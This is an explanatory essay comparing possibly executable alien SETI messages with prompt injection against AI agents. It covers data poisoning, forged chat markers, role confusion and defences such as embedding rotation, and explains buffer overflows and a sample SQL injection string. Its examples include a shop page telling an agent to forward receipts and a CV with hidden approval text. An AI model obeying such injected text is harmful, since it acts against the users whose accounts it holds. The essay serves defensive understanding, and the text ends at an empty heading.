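# Untrusted information as a possible executable threat, from alien signals to AI agents

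## Alien signals and AI agents as readers of strangers' messages

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find other civilisations by detecting their technology, mostly by listening for radio signals. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads text and then acts on it, for instance by sending an email. In both cases, a reader receives a message from a sender it cannot identify and can learn what the message contains only by processing it. "Reader" here means any program, person or AI model that takes in the message and may act on it.

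Reading a stranger's message is usually harmless. Someone who opens a letter, for example, can put it down again. A message can be dangerous when processing it is hard to separate from doing what it says, as when a computer opens an infected file and runs part of it before anyone decides whether to trust it. Some writers on SETI think a signal from space could affect the people or machines that decode it in a similar way, and they want to quarantine any such signal by restricting who and what may come into contact with it. This idea is untested because nobody has received an alien message. AI agents face the problem daily because anyone can write the web pages and emails they read.

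### Listening for signals from space

SETI here means passive listening, in which astronomers point a telescope at the sky and record what arrives. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI, or "active SETI") is the deliberate sending of transmissions towards other stars. The usual objection to METI is that it might reveal Earth's location to someone hostile. Passive listening does not reveal Earth's location, so any danger in it must come from the received signal.

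Radio searches look mainly for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, because transmitters often concentrate their emission while natural sources tend to spread it widely. A drift in frequency is a second clue. *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) explains that a transmitter on a rotating, orbiting planet moves relative to the telescope, so the Doppler effect slowly shifts the frequency the telescope receives. Satellites, aircraft and other equipment on and around the Earth produce signals that look much the same, and most of the work is telling these apart from a possible alien signal.

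In *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 2021 recordings of 33 planetary systems from FAST, a 500-metre radio telescope in China. One of the receiver's 19 beams points at the target and the other 18 watch nearby patches of sky, so a signal that appears in several beams probably comes from the Earth. According to Starr, filtering reduced the software's 139,127 initial detections to two of particular interest, one of which an earlier analysis had already attributed to interference. The other came from the direction of K2-155, a red dwarf star some 238 light-years away, and appeared only in the beam on the target. Its frequency drifted by 0.038 hertz per second, or about 46 hertz over a typical twenty-minute observation, which spans six of the recorder's frequency channels.

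Li and colleagues class the signal as a low-priority candidate, even though it looks as a signal from another planet should. Similar features appeared at nearby frequencies when the telescope was pointing at other stars in the same session, the signal was far stronger in one polarisation than in the other, and a comb of evenly spaced interference lines ran through that part of the spectrum. They conclude that a human or instrumental origin is more plausible, although they did not identify the source. *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX* (Williams, 2026) surveys SETI's long record of such close calls. As of late 2026, no one has confirmed a signal from an alien civilisation.

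A confirmed alien signal might not contain a readable message. A beacon, such as a steady tone, shows only that a sender exists, while an information-rich signal carries content that the receiver can recover, such as images, data, or perhaps code. Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, told Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, that the impact of a detection depends a good deal on which kind it is. Cooper's example of the uninformative kind is the "Wow!" signal, a strong burst that the Big Ear telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977. If a distant transmitter produced it, the telescope may have detected only its raw energy and missed any content.

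Search instruments commonly have this limit. The FAST recordings keep one power reading per channel every ten seconds, so a tone switched on and off once a second would leave much the same trace as a continuous one. SC Media's *et could hack internet* reports that Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, gave this kind of averaging as a reason not to worry about hostile content. His point holds for the search itself, but it would not hold for long after a confirmed detection, because astronomers would then have strong reason to point more sensitive receivers at the same spot and record the content.

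### Language models and agents

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that continues a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or fragments of words, which the software represents as numbers. Given the tokens so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the model computes a probability *P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) for every token that could come next. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes several hundred of these steps.

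A model's context window is the sequence of tokens it works from. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, the window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the parts different weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the model runs the same computation over the whole sequence. It may therefore follow an instruction on the page as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

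Before a model is used, training sets its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. In the first stage, software runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights little by little, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later stages adjust them again to favour outputs that follow instructions or solve problems. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a web page in the context window can affect the model's output only while its text, or something derived from it, is there. A document in the training data can alter the weights and so affect every later conversation with that model, including conversations with people who have never seen the document. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

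A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can carry out, such as fetching a web page, searching a mailbox, running code or paying for something. The model writes a request in an agreed format. The software recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the context window as more text. The model then uses the longer text to write its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or has to wait for the user.

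A household errand shows how this goes. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of December 2026, describes an assistant noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checking the shop's price-match policy and starting a refund request once the user approves. In outline, an agent could handle the job like this:

1. The model reads the user's standing instruction to look out for savings, and requests a search of the mailbox for receipts.
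2. The software runs the search and adds the shop's receipt to the context window.
3. The model requests the shop's current price and its refund policy, and the software adds the text of both pages.
4. The model drafts a refund request and asks the user to approve it.
5. After the user agrees, the software sends the request.

By the fourth step, the context window contains text from the developer, the user and the shop. The shop can state its prices and policy, but it has no right to give the agent orders. If its page also contained a line telling AI assistants to forward the customer's other receipts, that line would appear in the same sequence as the user's instruction.

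OpenAI launched the assistants in its announcement, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on its $100-a-month plan and extended them to its $20 plan on 2 December, as *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats. With permission, it can fill in saved website logins, and it can draw on what ChatGPT remembers about the user's work. Text can persist in this kind of memory after the session in which the model read it, without any change to the weights. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a scheduling thread, and everyone else on the thread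 will then be writing to the agent too.

Meta's rival assistant, Muse, drew more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users decide whether Muse may only read their mail or also send messages for them, and that it asks for their approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Keverenge likewise notes that the user of a Dot approves every purchase. But by the time the user sees the request, the model has already read the stranger's page, which may have influenced the request.

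### The dangerous message in fiction and early research

People worried about dangerous messages from space long before anyone could mislead an AI agent with an email. Frank Drake carried out the first radio search for alien signals, Project Ozma, in 1960. The following year the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot. In Cooper's account of the plot, scientists receive a radio message from the Andromeda galaxy with instructions for building an advanced computer, and they build it. The computer then gives them instructions for making a living being in the form of a young woman, whom it uses in an attempt to take over humanity.

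Later stories varied what the message offered and what came of it. Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) includes a message with instructions for making possibly dangerous substances, and leaves its meaning unresolved. In Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985), some characters fear that the machine described in the message is a weapon, but it turns out to be a means of transport. In the film *Species* (1995), aliens send a recipe for limitless fuel, which makes them look friendly, along with a design for a hybrid creature that goes on to kill people.

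The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed the idea outside fiction in *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of machine intelligence. He considered messages that could spread from star to star by getting each civilisation that received them to build something and pass them on. Such a message could keep travelling after its original sender had disappeared, much as a computer virus can keep spreading after its author has lost interest in it.

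Richard Carrigan, of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in the United States, proposed that SETI researchers guard against harmful information in signals. He had also approached the danger through fiction in *The Siren Stars*, a novel he wrote with Nancy Carrigan, which was serialised in the magazine *Analog* in 1970. *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) compares such information with biological contamination from space, a remote risk that scientists already recognised, and suggests ways to decontaminate signals by altering or checking them so that they are safe to read. A second paper, "Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?", appeared in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2006. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), Carrigan wanted to understand the motives behind a message before anyone read too much of it, and likened the receiving scientists to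 Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast to hear the sirens. The whole proposal faces a difficulty, because it is unclear how anyone could learn a sender's motives without reading the message.

The television series *Pluribus* has since brought the idea to a much larger audience. In its opening, astronomers in New Mexico detect a repeating 78-second signal from Kepler-22, a system about 600 light-years away. The signal contains instructions for an RNA-based virus. Scientists make the virus, it escapes from the laboratory, and all but 13 people on Earth become part of a hive mind. As in *A for Andromeda*, the signal causes harm only because its human readers decode it and choose to build what it describes. Carrigan was more concerned that computers might run part of a message without anyone choosing to run it.

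### The questions in common

An AI agent falls somewhere between the laboratory and the computer. It interprets ordinary language, as a person does, and can act on what it reads within seconds. Whether a web page can sensibly be called a program that runs on an agent, or an alien message a program that runs on a civilisation, depends on the reader and on what "executable" means.

If some messages are executable in that sense, the next question is whether anyone can clean them before reading them, since cleaning also involves a kind of reading. Carrigan thought it worth trying, but Michael Hippke and John Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that it cannot work. The alternative is to accept that a bad message may get through and to restrict what the reader can do, so that it causes little damage whatever the message contains. Knowing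 where a message came from might also help. A company can often establish who sent an email or who runs a website, whereas an astronomer may have only a direction in the sky. That difference raises the question of how far experience with AI agents, which millions of people now use, can inform a debate about alien messages that has no confirmed case to work from.

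## When information counts as executable

As a working definition, a message is executable, relative to a reader, to the extent that it determines what the reader does beyond what the reader's designer or user meant to leave open. Having an effect is not enough, because any message changes its reader a little, if only by adding to what the reader has stored. The designer of a spelling checker, for instance, lets the document determine which words get a red underline. If a document could also make the checker delete files, it would be executable relative to that checker, though it might not be relative to another.

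The same text can therefore be safe for one reader and dangerous for the next. In *Exploit Programming* (2011), Bratus, Locasto and colleagues recall the Good Times hoax, a warning among early email users about a message that would harm anyone who read it. Experts laughed, because email was plain text and mail programs only displayed it. A few years later, mail programs began to accept web-style formatting and active code, and the experts were telling people not to open messages from strangers.

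The phrase "meant to leave open" refers to someone's intentions, which in software are usually the programmer's. The security researcher Thomas Dullien describes programming as making a general-purpose computer imitate a machine that does one job. Anything else an input can make the computer do is unintended. For an AI agent, the user's request also counts, and requests are often vague. The definition is less precise for human readers because they have no designer. The nearest substitute for a designer's intentions is what the person, or the institution they work for, decided to let the message determine before reading it.

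### Measuring control in bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. A thermostat reading that turns the heating on or off carries 1 bit of control. Text that steers an agent through five steps, with ten tools to choose from at each, selects one of 10⁵ sequences, which takes about 16.6 bits. Tool arguments, the details that go with each request, add more, such as about 33 bits for a ten-digit account number.

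To get from control to executability, subtract the control that the designer or user meant to give away:

excess = log₂(sequences the message can bring about) − log₂(sequences it was supposed to choose between)

The thermostat's excess is zero because the reading is meant to determine whether it switches on or off. In the errand with the overpriced television, the shop's page is meant to determine only whether the agent asks for a refund, which is 1 bit. If the page could steer all five steps, the excess would be 15.6 bits.

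These counts are ceilings, because they assume that the text fully determines each choice. Information theory has a finer measure for readers that respond unreliably. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines the "contamination" of a program as the mutual information *I*(*U*in, *T*out | *T*in), where *U*in is the untrusted input, *T*out the trusted output and *T*in the trusted input. This is how much someone who already knows the trusted input learns about the untrusted input from the output. In one example, a program receives one bit from a user and one from an attacker, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows the user's bit can work out the attacker's from the output, so the contamination is 1 bit. In another example, the user supplies a mask that lets through some digits of the attacker's binary number and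 blocks the rest, and the contamination equals the number of digits let through. An agent's permissions work somewhat like that mask.

Contamination is broader than executability. A faithful summary of a web page is full of information from the page, and Clarkson and Schneider count all of it as contamination, whatever the user then does with it, which is why the subtraction is needed. Neither figure measures harm. One bit that decides whether a payment goes out may matter far more than sixteen bits that decide which pages an agent opens.

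### Three routes from message to action

A message can come to select a reader's actions in three ways:

- The reader runs it as a program on purpose, as people do when they install software.
- It exploits a flaw in software whose author meant only to parse it, that is, to work out its structure so as to store or display it.
- It persuades the reader, who understands it and decides to act.

Each route has different requirements. A sender who hopes a stranger will run a program must write it for a machine the stranger owns or can build. An exploit requires a flaw in the software and usually detailed knowledge of that software. Persuasion requires neither, but the reader must be able to understand the message and have some reason to care about it. One route can also lead to another. In *A for Andromeda*, the message persuades scientists to build a computer, which then runs the rest of the message.

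### Code and data in one memory

The exploit route exists largely because nearly all modern computers are stored-program computers, which keep both instructions and data as numbers in the same memory. The number 65 stands for the letter A when a program displays it as text. On a 32-bit Intel processor, the same number is also an instruction to add one to a particular counter. Its role depends only on whether the processor fetches it as data or as an instruction.

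A buffer overflow takes advantage of this. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. The program keeps a return address nearby, which is the location of the instruction to go back to when the current routine finishes. A 100-byte name runs past the end of its space and overwrites that address. If the sender has chosen the extra bytes well, the new address points into the name itself, where the sender has put machine instructions. When the routine finishes, the processor jumps to the new address and runs those instructions. To arrange this, the sender has to know or guess how the program lays out its memory, which is much harder for a sender in another star system than for someone with a copy of the program.

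An obvious remedy is to forbid the processor to run anything in the part of memory meant for data. According to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), AMD built such a protection into its chips in 2003. The paper counts it as one of several layers, along with randomised memory addresses and safer programming languages, that took roughly three decades to bring overflows under control. The protection was not enough on its own because attackers had already found a way to do without instructions of their own. According to Bratus and colleagues, a hacker known as Solar Designer showed in 1997 that the overwritten address could point to useful code already in the computer's memory. In 2000 Tim Newsham chained several such calls together, and others soon learned to combine fragments of the target's code that its programmers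 had written for other purposes.

In these later attacks, the message is only a list of addresses and values. The processor runs none of the message's bytes as instructions, yet the message determines what the computer does. The definition above is based on what a message selects because a test that checked only whether the processor had executed the message's own bytes would classify such a message as harmless.

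Security researchers call the unplanned computer inside the target a weird machine. Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) describe it as a "more powerful, programmable execution environment than intended or expected". The fragments borrowed from the target are its instructions, and the crafted input is its program. A working exploit proves that the target can perform a computation its designers thought impossible.

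The field that grew from this idea, language-theoretic security, looks for the fault in how software decides which inputs to accept. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues treat all the valid inputs to a program as a language with a grammar, and the code that handles input as a recogniser, which should accept sentences of that language and reject everything else. How hard this is depends on the grammar. A very simple machine can check a fixed-length format, but nested structures need a machine with more memory. If the input language is as expressive as a general programming language, no procedure can decide in every case whether an input is valid. They advise keeping input languages as simple as the job allows and treating computational power as a privilege, because an attacker can use whatever power the recogniser has.

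Even short inputs can be unsafe if two programs parse them differently. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Researchers built one with several site names in a single field. The software library OpenSSL reported only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate as proof of identity for two banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site. This school recommends simple input languages, but an AI agent accepts any English text, and nobody has written a grammar that separates the English it should accept from the English it should reject.

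### A line that databases can enforce

In SQL injection, text entered as data runs as code. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A website might look up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types into a query such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '…'`. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the quoted name early, and the rest becomes part of the query. The condition is now true of every row, so the database returns the whole customer list.

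Many developers tried to filter out suspicious input with pattern-matching rules. Sassaman and colleagues explain that this fails because the rules are too weak to recognise a language as complex as SQL. They add that checking the full language has been impossible in principle since SQL gained a clause for recursive queries. They recommend defining a small, safe part of SQL for each application and accepting nothing else.

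The standard defence is a parameterised query, which avoids the need to check the input. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database sets the structure of the query before it processes the name, so it treats even hostile input as a name and looks for a customer who has it. In the terms used above, the visitor still selects which customer to look up, as the programmer intended, and the excess is zero.

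Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it may never have a comparably complete cure, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A database has separate operations for running a query and handling a value, so a programmer can keep the two apart. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that inherently lacks it.

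The post suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC argues that a language model is inherently confusable. Whoever deploys one should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should not use one where the remaining risk is too high. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, took much the same view six months later, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

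A database can look up a name by comparing characters, without understanding it. An agent handling a refund can't treat the shop's page as an inert string in this way, because it has to understand the refund policy, including sentences such as "send your receipt to this address".

### Marking tokens as instruction or data

Tokens can differ in authority. Many chat systems reserve a separate token for each marker that opens or closes a part of the context window. If an attacker types a marker's characters into a web page, the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, may encode them either as the reserved token or as several ordinary ones, even though the text is byte-for-byte identical in both cases.

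*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared encoding forged markers as reserved tokens with encoding them as ordinary text. The tests covered four families of open models and used fake tool results with an attacker's instruction between the markers. Ordinary encoding splits each marker into more tokens, so the version with reserved tokens was given the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. On three families, ordinary encoding cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, because the model detected the forged turn from its wording while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points.

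Only a choice in the surrounding software changed in this comparison, while the message and the model's weights stayed the same. This directly shows that whether a message is executable depends on both the message and its reader. But the software choice does not separate data from instructions as reliably as a parameterised query does. On three of the four model families, attackers looking for substitutes for the reserved tokens found ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way. The usual software option for breaking up markers also often misses those that surround tool results. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

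Models can misidentify who is speaking even when the markers are genuine. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity and found that models identify the speaker largely by the text's style. Text written in the style of a model's own reasoning registered as its own reasoning, even inside markers that assigned it to the user.

One response is to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers work on. Normally a word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) change this by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*).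 The application labels tokens as data according to where they came from, so the text of an email cannot change its own label. The researchers then trained the altered models on ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no practice attacks.

The researchers measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position but not in the second. Rotation raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over conventional models trained on the same examples. Averaged across the models, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, the model followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation seems to have caused the gain. In some combinations of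 model and benchmark, however, attacks succeeded slightly more often with rotation. All the tests were also single exchanges, without the long run of tool results that an agent accumulates.

Pant and colleagues argue that no method of this general kind can give a guarantee. Suppose someone sees only a model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to say whether the source was trusted, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest achievable error rate is

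*P* = ½(1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which ranges from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible judge is wrong 5% of the time. In an ordinary model, words like "the" have the same embedding in instructions and in data, so the distance is less than 1 and some error is unavoidable. They add that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that determine the model's actions, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to reword or encode an attack.

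The step about shared embeddings does not apply to the rotated ones, where "the" has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. For the deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. Yet the experiments of Zverev and colleagues suggest that telling sources apart is not the only problem. A simple classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens in the rotated model's first layer with perfect accuracy, but some attacks still worked. The model contained information about the source but did not always use it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the difficulty as making source labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

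Pant and colleagues exempt designs in which untrusted text cannot reach the decision at all. Some of these designs would process the text in a separate network or block its path to the calculations that control actions, and others would have a program outside the model control permission to use tools. With a strict barrier, however, an agent cannot use the shop's page to decide whether to ask for the refund. The NCSC's conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form. Developers can train a language model to distinguish instructions from data, but so far this has been a learned tendency, whereas a database follows a rule.

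### Six hard cases

A bitmap picture is the simplest case in Hippke and Learned's paper on alien messages. They cite a practice puzzle for SETI enthusiasts, a string of 1,902,341 bits. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests that the bits are the dots of rectangular pictures. If someone prints the dots on paper, the message controls only where the ink goes, although the picture might still mislead or upset people. A picture file in a complicated format could do more if the program that opens it has a flaw, and so could a picture of written instructions if it is shown to an AI model that can read them.

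TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use to write their papers, is also a full programming language. Hippke and Learned conclude that a message in TeX "is in fact code". Typesetting the message does run it, but how much it can then control depends on what the typesetting program can access. On a sealed computer that can only produce a page, even an elaborate TeX program determines little beyond the marks on that page and how long the computer runs, which could be indefinitely. Computational power is a privilege in Sassaman and colleagues' sense, but it gives a program control over the outside world only through the computer's connections.

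The risk of opening a compressed archive depends on who supplies the decompressor. If the reader already has one, the archive is data for a known program, and the main risks are a flaw in that program or an archive of tens of kilobytes that expands until it fills the disk. An alien sender could not assume that the reader has a suitable decompressor and might include the decompression method in the message. Hippke and Learned point out that the reader would then have to run the sender's code, because nobody can carry out billions of steps by hand.

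A blueprint does nothing until someone builds from it. Engineers who understand what every part of a design does will build it for their own reasons, and can leave out what they do not want. If they follow the design without understanding it, the message determines what they build and everything the device then does. Hippke and Learned, for example, imagine a cure for cancer that arrives as plans for tiny robots whose workings nobody on Earth can understand.

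Their example of a threat in plain words is a message that the Sun will explode tomorrow. The threat is empty, since the Sun is far too light to become a supernova, but it might still cause panic. The sender has little say over who panics or what they do, so the message carries few bits of control even if it does a lot of harm. A threat with a demand attached ("transmit the following, or else") would carry more if people gave in.

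A document addressed to an AI agent can be fully executable, because a single line may determine which tool the agent uses, who receives an email and what the email says. It is also hard to classify such a document as either persuasion or an exploit. When a model follows a sentence on a web page, no part of the software has to malfunction, so this looks like persuasion. A forged marker that the tokenizer accepts as genuine is closer to an exploit. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues comes close to measuring how much each contributes. The attack success that disappears when the marker becomes ordinary text was due to the tokenizer, and the rest was due to the meaning of the words. Not every instruction in a document is an attack. If the user has asked the agent to install a program by following its manual, the manual is supposed to determine the steps. If the user had only asked for a summary,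 the same manual would have more control over the agent than the task calls for.

### False messages and dangerous truths

A false message can cause harm without being executable. If a faulty sensor reports 10 degrees in a room that is at 25, the thermostat turns the heating on and the room overheats. The reading still determines only whether the heating is on or off, which is all the designer let it control. Similarly, an email with a false price can cost a shopping agent's user money. Limiting the agent to the actions its task requires would not prevent this, because its task is to compare prices and buy the cheaper item. The user would need a way to check whether the price is true.

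True information can also be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a standard example. The sequence can help a reader make the virus, but the reader still decides whether to make it. Restricting what a reader does while processing the text doesn't prevent this harm, because the danger comes from what people know afterwards. The usual precaution is to restrict who learns the information.

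One message can belong to more than one of these categories. The signal in *Pluribus* is an accurate recipe for a virus, so it would be an information hazard if someone who wanted to do harm had it. For the scientists who make the virus, who mean no harm, the signal is executable because they follow its steps without knowing what the result will do.

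## The argument that a signal from space could be dangerous

The case for treating a signal from space as dangerous combines five claims:

1. A hostile sender, or one whose messages spread copies of themselves, exists close enough for its signals to reach the Earth.
2. A program capable of serious harm is small enough to transmit.
3. The people who receive it can work out how to read it.
4. Someone runs it.
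5. Running it gives it power over things outside the computer.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. In his original version, Carrigan tried to avoid relying on the fourth claim because he feared that computers might run alien code by accident.

### Carrigan's alien virus

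Carrigan was concerned about SETI@home in particular. From 1999, this project at the University of California, Berkeley, cut recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope into pieces and sent them over the internet to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals. Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, reports Carrigan's fear that this could spread a harmful signal before anyone had checked it. He wanted the project to build in safeguards that would act as a quarantine. Carrigan's *The Ultimate Hacker* mentions the objection that the peculiarities of terrestrial computers form an "impenetrable firewall", and suggests ways to probe it.

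According to *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com report, Carrigan thought a message of under 100 kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, would need few precautions. A very long message worried him more because its purpose might not be clear.

The same report gives his reason for thinking that aliens might already be answering. Earth's early broadcasts had travelled about 50 light-years, past some 400 stars, and a civilisation at that distance could have replied at once. But the reply also takes time to travel, so one arriving within 50 years of the first broadcasts must come from within 25 light-years. That sphere has an eighth of the volume and therefore contains about 50 of those stars. Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, uses the delay as an objection. He writes that aliens more than 40 light-years away cannot know that people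 have personal computers, and that those beyond 80 light-years cannot know of computers at all. For a message arriving now, those distances should be roughly halved, which strengthens his point.

### Leech's calculation

In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, tries to work out how hard a blind attack would be. He had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). Leech considers a buffer overflow, in which input too long for its space overwrites a return address. He generously assumes that the aliens have guessed from television broadcasts that people use binary computers with eight-bit bytes and addresses of about 32 bits, and that the astronomers record every bit of the signal.

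The sender still has to guess how the astronomers' program arranges its memory, and Leech supposes there are 10⁸ possible layouts. It must also guess which address to write. He allows about 64 possible starting points for the relevant region of memory and roughly 10⁷ positions around each, which he rounds up to 10⁹ addresses. The chance that a blind attempt succeeds is then

1 / (10⁸ × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹⁷

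The shortest attempt he considers is 256 bytes long and takes about 0.025 seconds to send at 10 kilobytes a second. Sending all 10¹⁷ combinations would take about 80 million years. On average, one would succeed after half that time. If each attempt were 4,096 bytes, the longest he considers, sending them all would take more than a billion years. The sender gets no feedback, so it cannot work out the right combination one piece at a time.

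A correct guess only makes the processor jump into the message, which must then contain working instructions for a processor the sender has never examined. Leech allows 400 bytes for code that wipes a disk and another 400 for code that spreads to other computers. For comparison, the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes.

He rounds the number of possible payloads loosely. A byte has 256 values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁶³, sequences of 400 bytes, but he gives 10⁹⁸⁰. For 800 bytes there are about 10¹⁹²⁷, and he gives 10²⁰⁰⁰. If 10⁹ of the longer sequences would work, as he guesses, a random one works about once in 10¹⁹¹⁸ tries instead of once in 10¹⁹⁹¹. The correction does not affect his conclusion, since no transmitter could send a noticeable fraction of the possible sequences in either case.

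The 10⁻¹⁷ figure is less reliable than the payload figure, because attackers on Earth often don't need the exact return address. They repeat the address many times so that its position matters less, and they put instructions that do nothing in front of the payload so that an approximate address is good enough. An alien could copy the first trick, but the second requires the target's machine language, which the sender doesn't know. The sender is missing about 56 bits of information about where to aim and nearly 6,400 about what to write.

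A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article about Carrigan concluded that if a signal did work as a computer virus, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from space.

Shostak's other objection, that SETI receivers average signals over seconds or minutes and so destroy any message, is weaker than Leech's. He told Space.com that it was less true of optical searches, which could record a series of ones and zeros sent as flashes of laser light. It is also less true of SETI@home. *SETI@home* (2025), the project's technical account, describes analysis at frequency resolutions from 0.075 to 1,221 hertz. Separating frequencies Δ*f* apart takes roughly 1/Δ*f* seconds of signal, so those resolutions correspond to about 13 seconds and 0.8 milliseconds. At the short end, fairly fast changes in the signal would survive. The volunteers' computers also had to hold the recorded samples before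 averaging them. Their main protection from alien code was that the sender could not know how they worked.

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier treated the idea as a joke in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (2005), calling it the most bizarre "movie-plot threat" to date. He uses that term for vivid scenarios that attract more worry than their likelihood deserves. He gave no argument of his own, though he later added a link to what he called a good rebuttal. His dismissal seems fair for an accidental infection, but it does not address a message that people choose to run.

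### Turchin's replacement for the virus

In Leech's calculation, the attack fails because the sender has to guess which machine will run its code. In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Alexey Turchin agrees that a direct infection is implausible. But in his scenario the sender avoids guessing by describing the machine in the message, and he thinks the sender could easily find human help.

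In his scenario, a conspicuous beacon leads astronomers to a weaker transmitter nearby, which repeats a long binary message. The message begins with pictures, sent line by line as in early television. Some show radio components next to symbols for them. Anyone who can build a radio receiver should recognise the components and so learn the symbols. Later pictures use the symbols to show the circuit of a simple computer, and a program for that computer follows. The message also includes a reason to run the program, as bait.

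The computer can be very simple. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time according to a short table of rules. Given enough time and tape, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The receivers wouldn't have to build one, because a program on a laptop can simulate it. The simulation would be slow, but the first alien program could describe a faster machine to simulate next.

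This route, one of three from message to action, begins with persuasion and ends with people running a program on purpose. It does not require a software flaw, so Leech's numbers do not apply, but the sender depends on people understanding the message and choosing to act on it. The program is an AI that can adapt to whatever it finds on Earth, so the sender does not have to plan for that in advance. In *Malware from Space* (2018), Schneier remarked that people were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs than destroyed by alien malware, but in Turchin's scenario the alien malware is a malicious AI.

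### Sending a program across space

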